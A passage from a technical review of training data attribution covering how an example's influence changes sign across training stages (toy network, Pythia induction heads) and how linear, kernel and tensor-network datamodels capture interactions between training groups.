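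Suppose a simple solution has an average loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. Over n examples, the complex solution's total loss is lower by 0.01n, but its complexity penalty is higher by 20·log n, so it becomes more probable than the simple one at about 20,000 examples. Around that point, the probability of the simple solution falls from 89% to 11% over only about 460 examples.

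This theory concerns a posterior updated on more data, whereas gradient descent moves a single network through parameter space. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe the link between the two as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. Lee, Smith and colleagues call this link the main theoretical gap in their work.

### Splitting the covariance

Near a transition, suppose the posterior gives probability π to the earlier stage and 1 − π to the later one. The covariance between the loss on training example i and the target f then splits into two parts:

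Cov(ℓ_i, f) = average covariance within a stage + π(1 − π)·Δ_i·Δ_f

Δ_i is the mean loss on example i in the earlier stage minus its mean in the later stage, and Δ_f is the same difference for the target. Removing the example makes the stage that fits it worse more likely. To first order, this changes π by π(1 − π)·Δ_i, and each unit of change in π moves the average target by Δ_f, which gives the product.

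For example, suppose the covariance within each stage is 0.05, Δ_i is 1.0 and Δ_f is −0.5. The later stage fits the training example better but does worse on the query. A positive total means the example helps with the query.

| π | Within stages | Between stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.024 | +0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.024 | +0.026 |

The example is harmful while π is between 0.89 and 0.11, because it pushes the model towards a stage that is worse for the query. It becomes helpful again after the transition. The between-stage part can therefore explain a temporary reversal, but a lasting one requires the covariance within a stage to change too.

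Adding up scores should also work badly at transitions. If we ignore the spread of losses within each stage, removing five such examples at once adds 5 to the log-odds of the earlier stage.

| π before removal | Sum of five between-stage scores | Actual between-stage change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.119 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.247 |
| 0.05 | −0.119 | −0.418 |

The sum is too large in the first two cases because π cannot exceed 1. In the last case it is too small because the group brings back a stage that the model had nearly left. The BIF misses the interactions between examples that cause these errors.

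*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports experiments on three kinds of small singular model with a true posterior, including mixture models and reduced-rank regression. As the temperature of the posterior changed, susceptibilities, which measure how strongly the posterior responds to a perturbation, peaked near changes in the model's structure. The experiments varied the temperature and did not follow a training run.

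### The dog and the sparrow

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units. The network learns the features of eight living things. These items form a hierarchy: animals and plants, then mammals and birds within the animals, then individual species. Each item has its own input, so the network can learn that a dog resembles a sparrow only from the features it has to predict. When its starting weights are very small, it learns the broad distinctions first.

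Training on the dog example improved the network's performance on the sparrow while the network was learning to tell animals from plants. The example became harmful when the network began to separate mammals from birds, and the harm peaked as its internal representations of the two groups split apart.

To check the scores, they retrained the network without each item and compared its losses at every point in training with the original run's. The BIF followed these differences over time. However, the results shown use the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining in a wide search, so the match is partly due to tuning. They found that the correlation changed smoothly with the settings, which makes a lucky choice less likely.

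Leaving a training item out for the whole run mixes its effect at a given stage with its earlier effects. An additional time-specific test therefore removed data only during short windows. The networks trained with and without the item have the same history until the window starts, so a difference that appears during the window comes from the item's role at that stage.

The between-stage part of the covariance probably did not cause the reversal. In a flat direction, the localisation strength of 5,000 gives the samples a standard deviation of about 0.014 around the checkpoint. If the features are 0s and 1s, the weights must move by about 1 or more to learn a new distinction. The samples are therefore far too close to the checkpoint to cover both stages, and they mostly measure how the covariance within a small neighbourhood changes as training moves that neighbourhood.

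### Gradients alone reverse the sign

A simpler calculation gives the same reversal. Because each item has its own input, the dot product of two different items' gradients in this network is

(similarity of their prediction errors) × (similarity of their hidden representations)

where each similarity is itself a dot product. If the result is positive, a training step on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss.

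Suppose each item has one feature for every group it belongs to, including a group for all living things and one for its own species. Eight items then have 15 distinct features, which matches the number of outputs in the experiment. If the two layers start with small weights and stay balanced, the values for the dog and the sparrow are as follows.

| What the network has learnt | Similarity of errors | Similarity of hidden representations | Gradient product |
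|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| What all the items share | 0.125 | 0.48 | +0.06 |
| Animals and plants | −0.75 | 0.82 | −0.61 |
| Mammals and birds | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Before the network separates animals from plants, it makes some of the same mistakes on the dog and the sparrow, so correcting them for the dog also corrects them for the sparrow. Once it has learned what animals have in common, it predicts that every animal is half mammal and half bird. Training on the dog then moves this shared prediction towards "mammal", which is wrong for the sparrow. The conflict ends when the network represents mammals and birds separately.

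Retraining without the dog should show the same effect. With two mammals and two birds, the average animal is half mammal and half bird. Removing the dog makes it one-third mammal and two-thirds bird, so the sparrow's squared-error loss on those two features falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

The gradient product uses neither the Hessian nor the cubic and higher terms of the loss. Lee, Smith and colleagues also computed the damped classical influence function at successive points in training, and it showed a similar pattern to the BIF. In their search over sampler settings, the BIF agreed best with retraining under strong localisation, where it behaves much like a damped influence function.

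They also derived the influence in closed form by differentiating the solution of the learning dynamics with respect to one item's weight. In this formula, changing the weight affects how strongly the network has learnt each distinction at a given moment. It also rotates the distinctions themselves, so removing the dog changes how the network represents "animal". The toy experiment shows that influence depends on the stage of training. But because the formula is only a first derivative in the data weights, the experiment gives no reason to think that predicting the sign requires higher-order terms.

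The reversal also can't be detected from the fully trained network. The network has enough capacity to fit every item exactly, so with enough training the sparrow's loss reaches zero with or without the dog. Someone who measured the effect only at the end would correctly conclude that removing the dog makes no difference to the sparrow's final loss.

### Brackets and repetition in Pythia

For language models, Lee, Smith and colleagues sorted the tokens of ordinary text into structural classes, which were left and right delimiters (such as opening and closing brackets), formatting, parts of words, ends of words, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it follows the same token as it did earlier in the text, like the second B in "A B … A B". They measured the average influence between classes at public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, using 600 sequences of 55 tokens and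 800 draws per checkpoint.

Delimiters showed the clearest change of sign. Very early in training, training on left delimiters improved the model's predictions of right delimiters, and vice versa, but this influence became increasingly harmful as the model learnt to tell them apart. This resembles the example of the dog and the sparrow, since opening and closing brackets share many features, but the model must eventually distinguish them to predict which one comes next.

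The result depends on how the tokens are grouped, though, because an average over a class can hide influences of both signs. When the delimiters were separated by type, the opening and closing forms of curly, square and angle brackets came to have a helpful influence on each other as training went on, while those of parentheses did not.

Influence between induction tokens began to strengthen at around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Lee, Smith and colleagues connect this with the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. But the start of the rise seems too early to fit this explanation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) cites earlier findings that these heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, or steps 1,000 to 2,400 for Pythia, which trains on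 about 2 million tokens per step. The early rise may reflect simpler statistics of repeated text, which the model can learn before it has induction heads.

The public checkpoints are sparse around the point where induction heads form, so the researchers trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on artificial sequences whose second half repeats the first, with no tokens shared between sequences. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while influence between the unrepeated halves did not. Since the sequences share no tokens, the increase must come from the model processing repetition in the same way across sequences.

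These measurements are good evidence that the relationships between losses change during training. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if the data changed, because Lee, Smith and colleagues retrained the toy network without the dog but did not retrain Pythia without particular tokens. The language-model scores are also correlations, which do not estimate how large an effect removing a token would have.

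### Changing the data at different times

They directly tested timing for induction in a smaller transformer with 3 million parameters. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Early, before step 2,000 | Delayed or disrupted |
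| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Similar formation, but strength lasted longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

The heads formed at about step 7,000 without intervention, and as early as step 5,000 with extra weight in the later windows. The BIF of the unmodified run had indicated that induction tokens interfered with each other early and helped each other later, so it correctly predicted the direction of these effects.

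This is the strongest evidence that the timing of influence matters in a language model, but the test was small, with one run per window, and it concerns a whole class of tokens. The windows that worked were also those closest to when the heads would have formed anyway, so a simple rule of adding relevant data shortly before a transition would have led to much the same prediction without influence scores.

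In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used EK-FAC influence functions, restricted to the parameters of a single attention head, to find the individual training samples that most affected induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by score, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples made little difference. First-order scores were therefore accurate enough to find data that changes the timing of a transition.

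They also found that highly influential samples were spread evenly over training, and that samples from before, during or after the transition all worked when inserted into steps 1,400 to 1,500. This seems to conflict with the idea of stages. But this experiment moved different texts into the same window, whereas Lee, Smith and colleagues gave extra weight to the same kind of text in different windows. Both results can hold if a text's effect depends on the state of the model when it trains on that text, and if suitable texts are common throughout the corpus.

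Chen, Luo and Pan found a sign of interaction between samples when they added many of them to Pythia-14M's training data. With up to 50,000 added samples, synthetic texts built from the influential patterns strengthened induction heads more than natural samples did. With 100,000, the natural samples did better. They attribute this to redundancy in the synthetic texts, which came from a limited set of patterns. Fixed scores cannot predict such a crossover because they assign the same influence to the last synthetic text as to the first.

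Wang and Murfet move from predicting a transition to steering it. Their susceptibilities are covariances much like the BIF, but the target is a measure of one component's contribution to the loss. They could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model by reweighting the tokens most closely tied to that circuit.

They also trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets, where two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are equally many of each kind. Reweighting the examples changed the proportion of trained models that learnt each algorithm. Here π is the share of training runs that end in one solution, and the between-stage part of the covariance describes how an example changes that share. Averaged over many runs, this part could matter even if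 no single model mixes the two solutions.

### Effects along the way and effects at the end

A training sample's influence at a checkpoint can differ greatly from its influence on the final model. In Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments, the models trained with samples removed or repeated eventually reached comparable induction scores. Those samples affected when the induction heads formed, but had much less effect on whether the final model had them.

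Metagradients also account for training order, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues note that a metagradient score is a sum over training steps, so it is defined only for a specified window of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues raise the related concern that helpful and harmful contributions may cancel in the total. That cancellation is correct for deciding whether to delete a document and retrain, but it hides the information needed to decide when in training to show the document.

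Other work has found that an example's effect depends on when it is used in training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces the idea to studies that removed an example from one training step instead of from the whole dataset. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) found that data from early and late in training had the greatest effect on the final model, so a single checkpoint from the middle of the run would give a poor estimate of either effect.

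*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sampled 1,000 examples between successive checkpoints and measured whether each one's update moved the model towards its final parameters or away from them. The share that moved it away reached about 6% at around step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end of training. These examples were not necessarily harmful. Near the end, the model is already close to its final parameters, so ordinary noise in an example's gradient can more easily move it away from them.

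*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that progress in parameter space does not prove progress on a capability. It leaves open which decisions need scores from the whole run and which need only the final checkpoint. The induction experiments suggest that scheduling data needs scores from the whole run, because the same extra weight delayed the formation of induction heads when applied in one window and sped it up in another.

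## Training facts that matter only in combination

A training example's effect on a model depends on when it appears in training and on the rest of the training data. Answering "Where was the author of this novel born?" requires two facts, who wrote the novel and where that person was born. If the two facts come from different documents, neither document helps a language model answer the question unless the other is also in the training set.

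Gradient-based methods, including the pairwise correction, estimate such effects from a trained model. A datamodel is instead a function fitted to the results of many retrainings. It predicts a model's behaviour from a list of which examples or groups were in that model's training set. It needs no gradients or Hessian, so it can include interactions of any order if there are enough retrained models to estimate them.

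### The subset expansion

Divide the training data into d groups, and let z_i be 1 if group i is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Let v(z) be the outcome of training on the included groups, such as 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show that every such function has exactly one expansion of the form

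v(z) = c₀ + Σ c_i z_i + Σ c_ij z_i z_j + Σ c_ijk z_i z_j z_k + …

where the sums run over single groups, pairs, triples and so on, up to all d groups at once. The pair coefficient compares four training runs:

c₁₂ = v(both) − v(only 1) − v(only 2) + v(neither)

The pair term for groups 1 and 2 is zero if adding group 2 to an otherwise empty training set has the same effect whether or not group 1 is there. A linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-group terms, so it is additive. A quadratic datamodel also keeps the pair terms. "Order" here means the number of groups of examples that interact, and does not involve the network's parameters.

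### Two facts that are both needed

Suppose group 1 contains one of the two facts about the novel, group 2 contains the other, and the model answers correctly only if it has trained on both. Then v = z₁z₂, which has no terms in z₁ or z₂ alone. A linear datamodel can still fit part of this product.

If each group is included with probability ½, independently of the other, the four possible training sets are equally likely. The outcome is 1 in only one of them, so its average is ¼ and its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16.

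Suppose the outcome is 1 when groups 1 and 2 are both in the training set and 0 otherwise, and each group is included independently half the time. Adding group 1 changes the outcome from 0 to 1 if group 2 is present and changes nothing otherwise, so its average effect is ½. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that each example's coefficient in the best linear datamodel is its average effect. Both groups therefore have a coefficient of ½, and the constant must be −¼ to match the average outcome of ¼.

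| Groups included | Outcome | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Only 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Only 2 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The squared error is 1/16 in every row. That is one third of the variance, so the best additive datamodel explains the other two thirds.

The same steps work for k facts. The outcome is 1 with probability 2^(−k), which gives it a variance of 2^(−k)(1 − 2^(−k)). Adding one group matters only if the other k − 1 are present, so each coefficient is 2^(−(k−1)). Each z_i has a variance of ¼, so together the k single terms explain k × ¼ × 4^(−(k−1)) = k·4^(−k). Dividing this by the total variance gives

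share explained = k/(2^k − 1)

This is 43% for three facts, 27% for four and 1% for ten.

These shares depend on how much data the experimenter removes. If each group stays with probability p, the share becomes k·p^(k−1)(1 − p)/(1 − p^k). With p = 0.99, the share is 98% even for four facts (k = 4), because two of them are rarely missing at once. Small random removals can therefore make facts that only have an effect together look almost additive. This fits with MAGIC becoming less accurate when more data was removed.

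### Two sources that can replace each other

Now suppose that both groups contain the same fact and either is enough to teach it. The outcome is

v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

The pair coefficient is −1 because the second source adds nothing once the first is present. This is the previous case with success and failure swapped, so with p = ½ the best additive datamodel again has coefficients of ½ and explains 67% of the variance.

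With p = 0.99, the share falls to 2%. Removing one source has no effect, and the full effect appears only when both are missing, which happens in one training set in 10,000. An additive score therefore describes redundancy worse when an experimenter removes fewer examples, which is the opposite of how it behaves for complementarity.

A linear datamodel and a derivative at the full dataset also disagree here. If we use the expansion for fractional weights, the derivative for group 1 is 1 when both facts are needed and 0 when either source is enough, while the datamodel's coefficient is ½ in both cases. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, show in general that, to second order, a linear datamodel's coefficients equal the derivatives that influence functions estimate plus a correction that depends on p and on the interactions.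 The two agree only if the interactions are small. In a simple classification task where the effects were almost additive, their correlation was 0.96.

The additive prediction gets worse as the number of copies grows. If ten documents state the same fact and p = ½, each has a coefficient of 1/512, because it matters only when the other nine are absent. The ten coefficients predict that removing all the documents will lower the outcome by about 0.02, but it actually falls by 1.

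### Why linear datamodels worked on images

Linear datamodels have predicted the results of retraining image classifiers very well. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on random halves of a satellite-image dataset. For each image they studied, they fitted a linear datamodel with a penalty that sets most small coefficients to zero. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the average results of retraining at more than 0.99.

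The datamodels also worked on training sets unlike those random halves. Ilyas and colleagues used them to choose which training images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images made the model's prediction wrong. An additive method can therefore find a small group of training images with a large joint effect, at least on this dataset.

The choice of target partly explains this success. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, rather than whether the classifier was right or its probability for the correct class. Suppose that a test image has ten related training images, each of which adds 1 to the log-odds of the correct class, starting from −5. With all ten, the log-odds are +5 and the probability is 0.993. Removing one image lowers the probability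 by only 0.011, so summing the effects of ten separate removals gives a fall of 0.11, but removing all ten together lowers it by 0.987. The effects on the log-odds do add up, since each removal lowers them by 1 and removing all ten lowers them by 10.

Saunshi and colleagues study a simple model in which a prediction succeeds only when more than half of the related examples are present. They prove that a group's effect on the outcome can then exceed the sum of its members' average effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. They also prove that if the probability of success is instead a sigmoid function of the number of related examples, the examples' effects on the log-odds add exactly.

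Switching to log-odds does not help when a fact is missing. If the log-odds are +3 with both facts about the novel and −3 with either or both missing, they are still a constant plus a multiple of z₁z₂, and an additive datamodel still explains only 67% of their variance. Image classification is probably different because each prediction draws on many training images. A random half of CIFAR-10 still contains about 2,500 images of every class, but a random half of a text corpus may not state a rare fact at all.

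Saunshi and colleagues also give a general condition for the additive part to dominate. They compare the outcomes of training on two random training sets, where the second set keeps each example's status in the first, in or out, with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise. A term that involves i examples contributes to the agreement between the two outcomes only if all i statuses are kept, so its contribution is multiplied by ρ^i. If the average product of the two outcomes stays close to its maximum when ρ is small, a property they call noise stability, then terms of order two and above must be small. One would expect noise stability when the training set is large and no small group of examples is decisive.

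They used this relationship to estimate the non-additive part for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For almost half of the images, this part was less than 10% of the total. The fit was good where models were confidently right or wrong, and much worse near the decision boundary.

However, that total includes the square of the average margin as well as the margin's variance. If an image has an average margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the constant term accounts for 25 of the 26 units, so the non-additive part cannot exceed 4% even if none of the variation is additive. The average margin is close to zero near the decision boundary, which alone would make the fit look worse there. The estimates show that a constant plus a linear function usually predicts the margin well, but they are weaker evidence of how well it predicts the differences between training sets.

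*ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted a datamodel with a small number of interaction terms on CIFAR-10 and found redundancy between very similar training images and synergy between images of different classes. These examples are for individual test images and do not show how much of the variation such interactions cause.

### Kernel surrogates

Adding every pair to a datamodel quickly produces too many coefficients to estimate. Zhang and colleagues avoid listing them by comparing whole training sets. Their kernel surrogate predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for subsets already tried, with weights that depend on how similar the subsets are:

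similarity = exp(−γ × number of groups in which the two subsets differ)

Kernel ridge regression fits the weights, and held-out subsets determine γ. The prediction is a smooth function of the whole combination of groups, so the effect of adding one group can depend on which others are present.

They compared the method with a linear datamodel and several gradient-based methods, including the Bayesian influence function (BIF). The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for random subsets, averaged over five runs.

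| Task | BIF | Linear datamodel | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the first two tasks, Zhang and colleagues train a small transformer on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). In the sentiment and coin-flip tasks, they vary the examples in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter language model, so these results concern combinations of prompt examples, not training data. The kernel surrogate had the best average on all five tasks. Its largest relative gain was on modular addition, but its standard deviation across runs there was 0.12, as large as the gain.

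Linearising the network's outputs around its starting parameters, as TRAK does around the trained ones, makes it possible to fit the surrogate without retraining for every subset. Each subset then requires only a regression on compressed gradients, which takes seconds. The examples still interact, because each regression is solved separately, without the curvature that the omitted examples would contribute. But a linearised network cannot form new features, so it may miss interactions between facts that the network must first learn how to combine. The linearisation changed the outputs by 0.4% to 2.4% on average, which may not be small compared with the differences between subsets.

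The training algorithm also affects how additive the outcomes are. On the quadratic arithmetic task, the linear datamodel's rank correlation fell to 0.01 by the end of training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, as the curvature of the loss grew. With two optimisers that keep the curvature low, the correlation stayed fairly stable. The kernel surrogate continued to fit well in all three cases.

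### Interaction degree and tensor rank

The interactions between training facts often have a simple structure, but a kernel treats all groups alike. Heidari and colleagues exploit this structure with two measures of a datamodel's complexity.

Interaction degree is the largest number of groups that appear together in one term of the subset expansion. A linear datamodel has degree one and a quadratic datamodel has degree two. If a question needs ten facts, each from a different group, the outcome is z₁z₂…z₁₀, which has degree ten, so a quadratic datamodel cannot represent it.

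Tensor rank counts something else. The outcomes for all 2^d subsets form a tensor, a table with d dimensions and two entries along each. Its rank is the smallest number R of products that add up to v:

v(z) = Σ (α_r1 + β_r1 z₁)(α_r2 + β_r2 z₂)…(α_rd + β_rd z_d), summed over r = 1, …, R

The ten-fact question has degree ten but rank one, because it is a single product. Ten interchangeable sources give 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₁₀), which also has degree ten but needs only two products. For m questions that each require their own set of facts, the rank is at most m, however many facts each question needs.

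The saving is large even for 24 groups.

| Form of datamodel | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear | 25 |
| Quadratic | 301 |
| Cubic | 2,325 |
| All terms up to degree six | 190,051 |
| Sum of four products | 192 |
| Separate value for every subset | 16,777,216 |

A tensor network datamodel is a function of this low-rank kind, fitted to the retraining outcomes. Heidari and colleagues test mainly two versions, the sum of products and the tensor train. A tensor train goes through the groups in a fixed order and updates a short list of numbers at each one, depending on whether the group is included. If a question needs one source for each of several facts, two numbers are enough, as long as the sources of each fact are next to each other in the order. One number records whether the earlier facts are covered, and the other whether the current one is. If the sources are scattered, the list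 has to record several unfinished facts at once, and each of them doubles its length.

### Retraining with 24 groups

The main experiment uses a task that Heidari and colleagues built to contain strong interactions. Each query gives a starting number and three relations, each adding a fixed amount. For example, the model might have to compute 2 → 6 → 13 → 16 from "+4", "+7" and "+3". Sums wrap around at 31. Two of the three relations in each query come from the removable training groups, with three interchangeable groups for each relation. The third comes from background data that is always present. The outcome is the log-probability of the correct final number after the model has generated the intermediate ones.

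They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on each of up to 1,024 random combinations of the 24 groups, at most 0.006% of all combinations. They then tested the fitted datamodels on 256 other combinations. An error of 1 in the table corresponds to always predicting the average, so 1 minus the error is the share of the variance explained. The last column gives the error, in units of log-probability, in predicting the effect of removing all three sources of a relation.

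| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely reduced the linear datamodel's error, so the error comes from the terms that datamodel lacks. Both tensor datamodels were more accurate with 512 subsets than any other datamodel was with 1,024.

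An idealised calculation shows where this advantage comes from. Suppose the outcome is 1 when both relations have at least one source and 0 otherwise, and each group is included half the time. Single terms then account for 40% of the variance, pairs for 41%, triples for 16% and larger combinations for 3%, so with unlimited data the error would be 0.60 for a linear datamodel, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.03 for a cubic one. The linear datamodel's actual error is close to 0.60, but the cubic datamodel's is 0.342, far above 0.03. The cubic datamodel has more than 2,000 coefficients to estimate from the roughly 800 training runs that remain after setting aside a fifth of the subsets for validation. The low-rank form therefore helps mainly because it needs fewer runs, and much less because it can represent interactions between four or more groups.

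The set-up favoured the tensor train in two ways. One of the candidate group orders was based on the known assignment of relations to groups, which a real user might not have. The outcome also had exactly the kind of structure that the method assumes. But the sum of products, which does not depend on group order, was almost as accurate. A third tensor network, arranged as a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel, so a low-rank form does not guarantee a good fit.

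The effect of removing a single group was much easier to predict, since two other sources of the same relation remained. The tensor train's error was 0.56, against 1.18 for the linear datamodel, but a baseline that used only the number of groups did as well as the tensor train.

### Finding interactions and choosing data

In a smaller version with 12 groups, each query needed three relations and each relation had two sources. Heidari and colleagues ranked all 220 triples by predicted three-way interaction strength and checked whether the eight triples that cover all three relations ranked highest. After 160 new training runs, the tensor train had an average precision of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.32 for the cubic datamodel. With 48 or 64 runs, the cubic datamodel was slightly better.

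This did not lead to better data selection. The three sets of four groups ranked highest by the cubic datamodel and by the kernel always covered every relation, while the tensor train's did so 98% of the time. In the 24-group task with 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's top-ranked set of three groups was complete for eight of the ten relation sequences, while those of the cubic datamodel, the kernel and the sum of products were complete for all ten.

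Selection is easier than prediction because many sets work equally well and a datamodel only needs to rank one of them first, even if it is wrong about most other subsets. In the 12-group task, the linear datamodel was still clearly worse, with 63% complete sets compared with 95% for the quadratic one, so most of the benefit came from adding pairs.

Exact leave-one-out scores failed almost entirely, yielding only 10% complete sets. Every relation had two sources, so removing any one group from the full dataset changed nothing and every score was zero. More accurate first derivatives or retraining would not have fixed this.

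Selecting groups one at a time by their Shapley values gave less consistent results. With 160 new runs, this method selected complete triples for 60% of the sequences when it used a linear datamodel combined with a tensor train, compared with 20% when it used the cubic datamodel. With 64 runs, the figure for the cubic datamodel had been 75%. Because each group gets a single score, the scores can't show that two high-scoring groups supply the same relation, so this method may select both even when the datamodel is accurate.

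The linear datamodeling score (LDS) has the same limitation if researchers compute it from summed scores. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups, in which training succeeds if it includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so every pair totals ½, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because the predictions are constant. In an eight-group version of the reasoning task, the kernel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true outcomes. The correlation was only 0.39 when the researchers converted the same datamodel into one score per group and summed them.

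### Fine-tuning pretrained models

There is less evidence from pretrained language models. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2-7B on documents about five associations between sports and music. For each association, four sport documents formed one group and four music documents formed another, making ten groups. They ran 96 fine-tunes, covering 88 different combinations of groups, and tested each datamodel on combinations that were not used to fit it.

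| Datamodel | R² on new combinations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 | 0.048 |
| Quadratic | 0.565 | 0.109 |
| Sum of five products | 0.668 | 0.084 |
| Average of several such fits | 0.734 | 0.061 |

The improvement from 0.579 to 0.668 is worthwhile but uncertain, because the standard deviations describe 15 splits of the same small set of runs rather than new experiments. Another procedure that chose the best of eight starting points for the same form of datamodel reached only 0.616. The quadratic datamodel may have failed to beat the linear one because it had 45 pair coefficients to estimate from fewer than 88 combinations. In a separate analysis, a quadratic datamodel and a sum of products each identified four of the five pairs that should interact most strongly.

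On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the gains were small. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on every combination of eight groups, which let them compute the groups' true Shapley values. With 128 of the 256 combinations, the typical error in the estimated values was 36% for the linear datamodel, 34% for the kernel and 33% for the tensor train. The error was 12% for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly without predicting every outcome. Across all the sample sizes they tried, kernel and low-degree datamodels did better than tensor networks. News topics can be learnt from many different articles, so there is little reason to expect strong high-order interactions in this task.

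The amount of interaction can also change during training. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with two to five operators, divided into eight groups, and measured all 256 combinations of groups at successive checkpoints. The non-additive part peaked at about 66% of the variance and fell to about 22% by the end. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the model learnt to solve such expressions, but redundant by the final checkpoint. A datamodel fitted only to finished models would have missed the period when the combination mattered most.

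### Dozens of groups, not millions of examples

Each data point used to fit a datamodel comes from a separate training run. *DsDm* (2024) notes that regression on retraining outcomes gives the correct linear coefficients if there are enough runs, but that doing that many runs takes a lot of compute. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues took 17 seconds on one GPU to train each network on half of the data, so their 300,000 networks took about 59 GPU-days. They trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets. Training a large language model that many times is infeasible.

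Estimating interactions takes even more compute. With 24 groups there are 276 pairs, but with 50,000 images there are 1.25 billion. A low-rank datamodel has fewer parameters, and their number grows more slowly as examples are added. A sum of four products over a million examples has eight million parameters, which is still far too many to estimate from a few thousand runs unless almost all of the examples have no effect. Heidari and colleagues tested 500 units, but these were prompt examples for a fixed model, so they didn't have to retrain it. Tensor trains and kernels were about equally accurate on coin flips, and kernels were more accurate on arithmetic word problems.

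More examples also make the relevant outcomes harder to observe. One document in a million changes the model less than a new random seed does. Random halves of the data also rarely omit every copy of a repeated fact, so even a datamodel with the right interaction terms would have almost no data to estimate them from.

Checking only whether an additive datamodel is adequate takes fewer training runs. The method of Saunshi and colleagues estimates the size of the non-additive part from pairs of overlapping training sets. The number of runs it needs depends on the desired precision but not on the number of examples. The method does not identify which examples interact.

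Grouping training examples leaves fewer coefficients to estimate and makes the important cases less rare. If all the copies of a fact are in one group, half of the random training sets omit the fact entirely, and its effect becomes a single term. If the two facts about the novel are in the same group, z₁z₂ becomes one variable, which a linear datamodel can represent exactly. Whether an effect counts as an interaction therefore depends partly on how the experimenter divides the data.

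It is hard to know which examples to group before fitting the datamodel. In the reasoning experiments, the groups matched the relations by construction. In a real corpus, a search for similar text could find most copies of a fact, but facts that complement each other may have little text in common. The document about the novel and the document about its author's birthplace might share only the author's name. First-order scores are also unreliable for finding groups, because every copy of a fact can score close to zero even if removing all the copies would make the model lose the fact.
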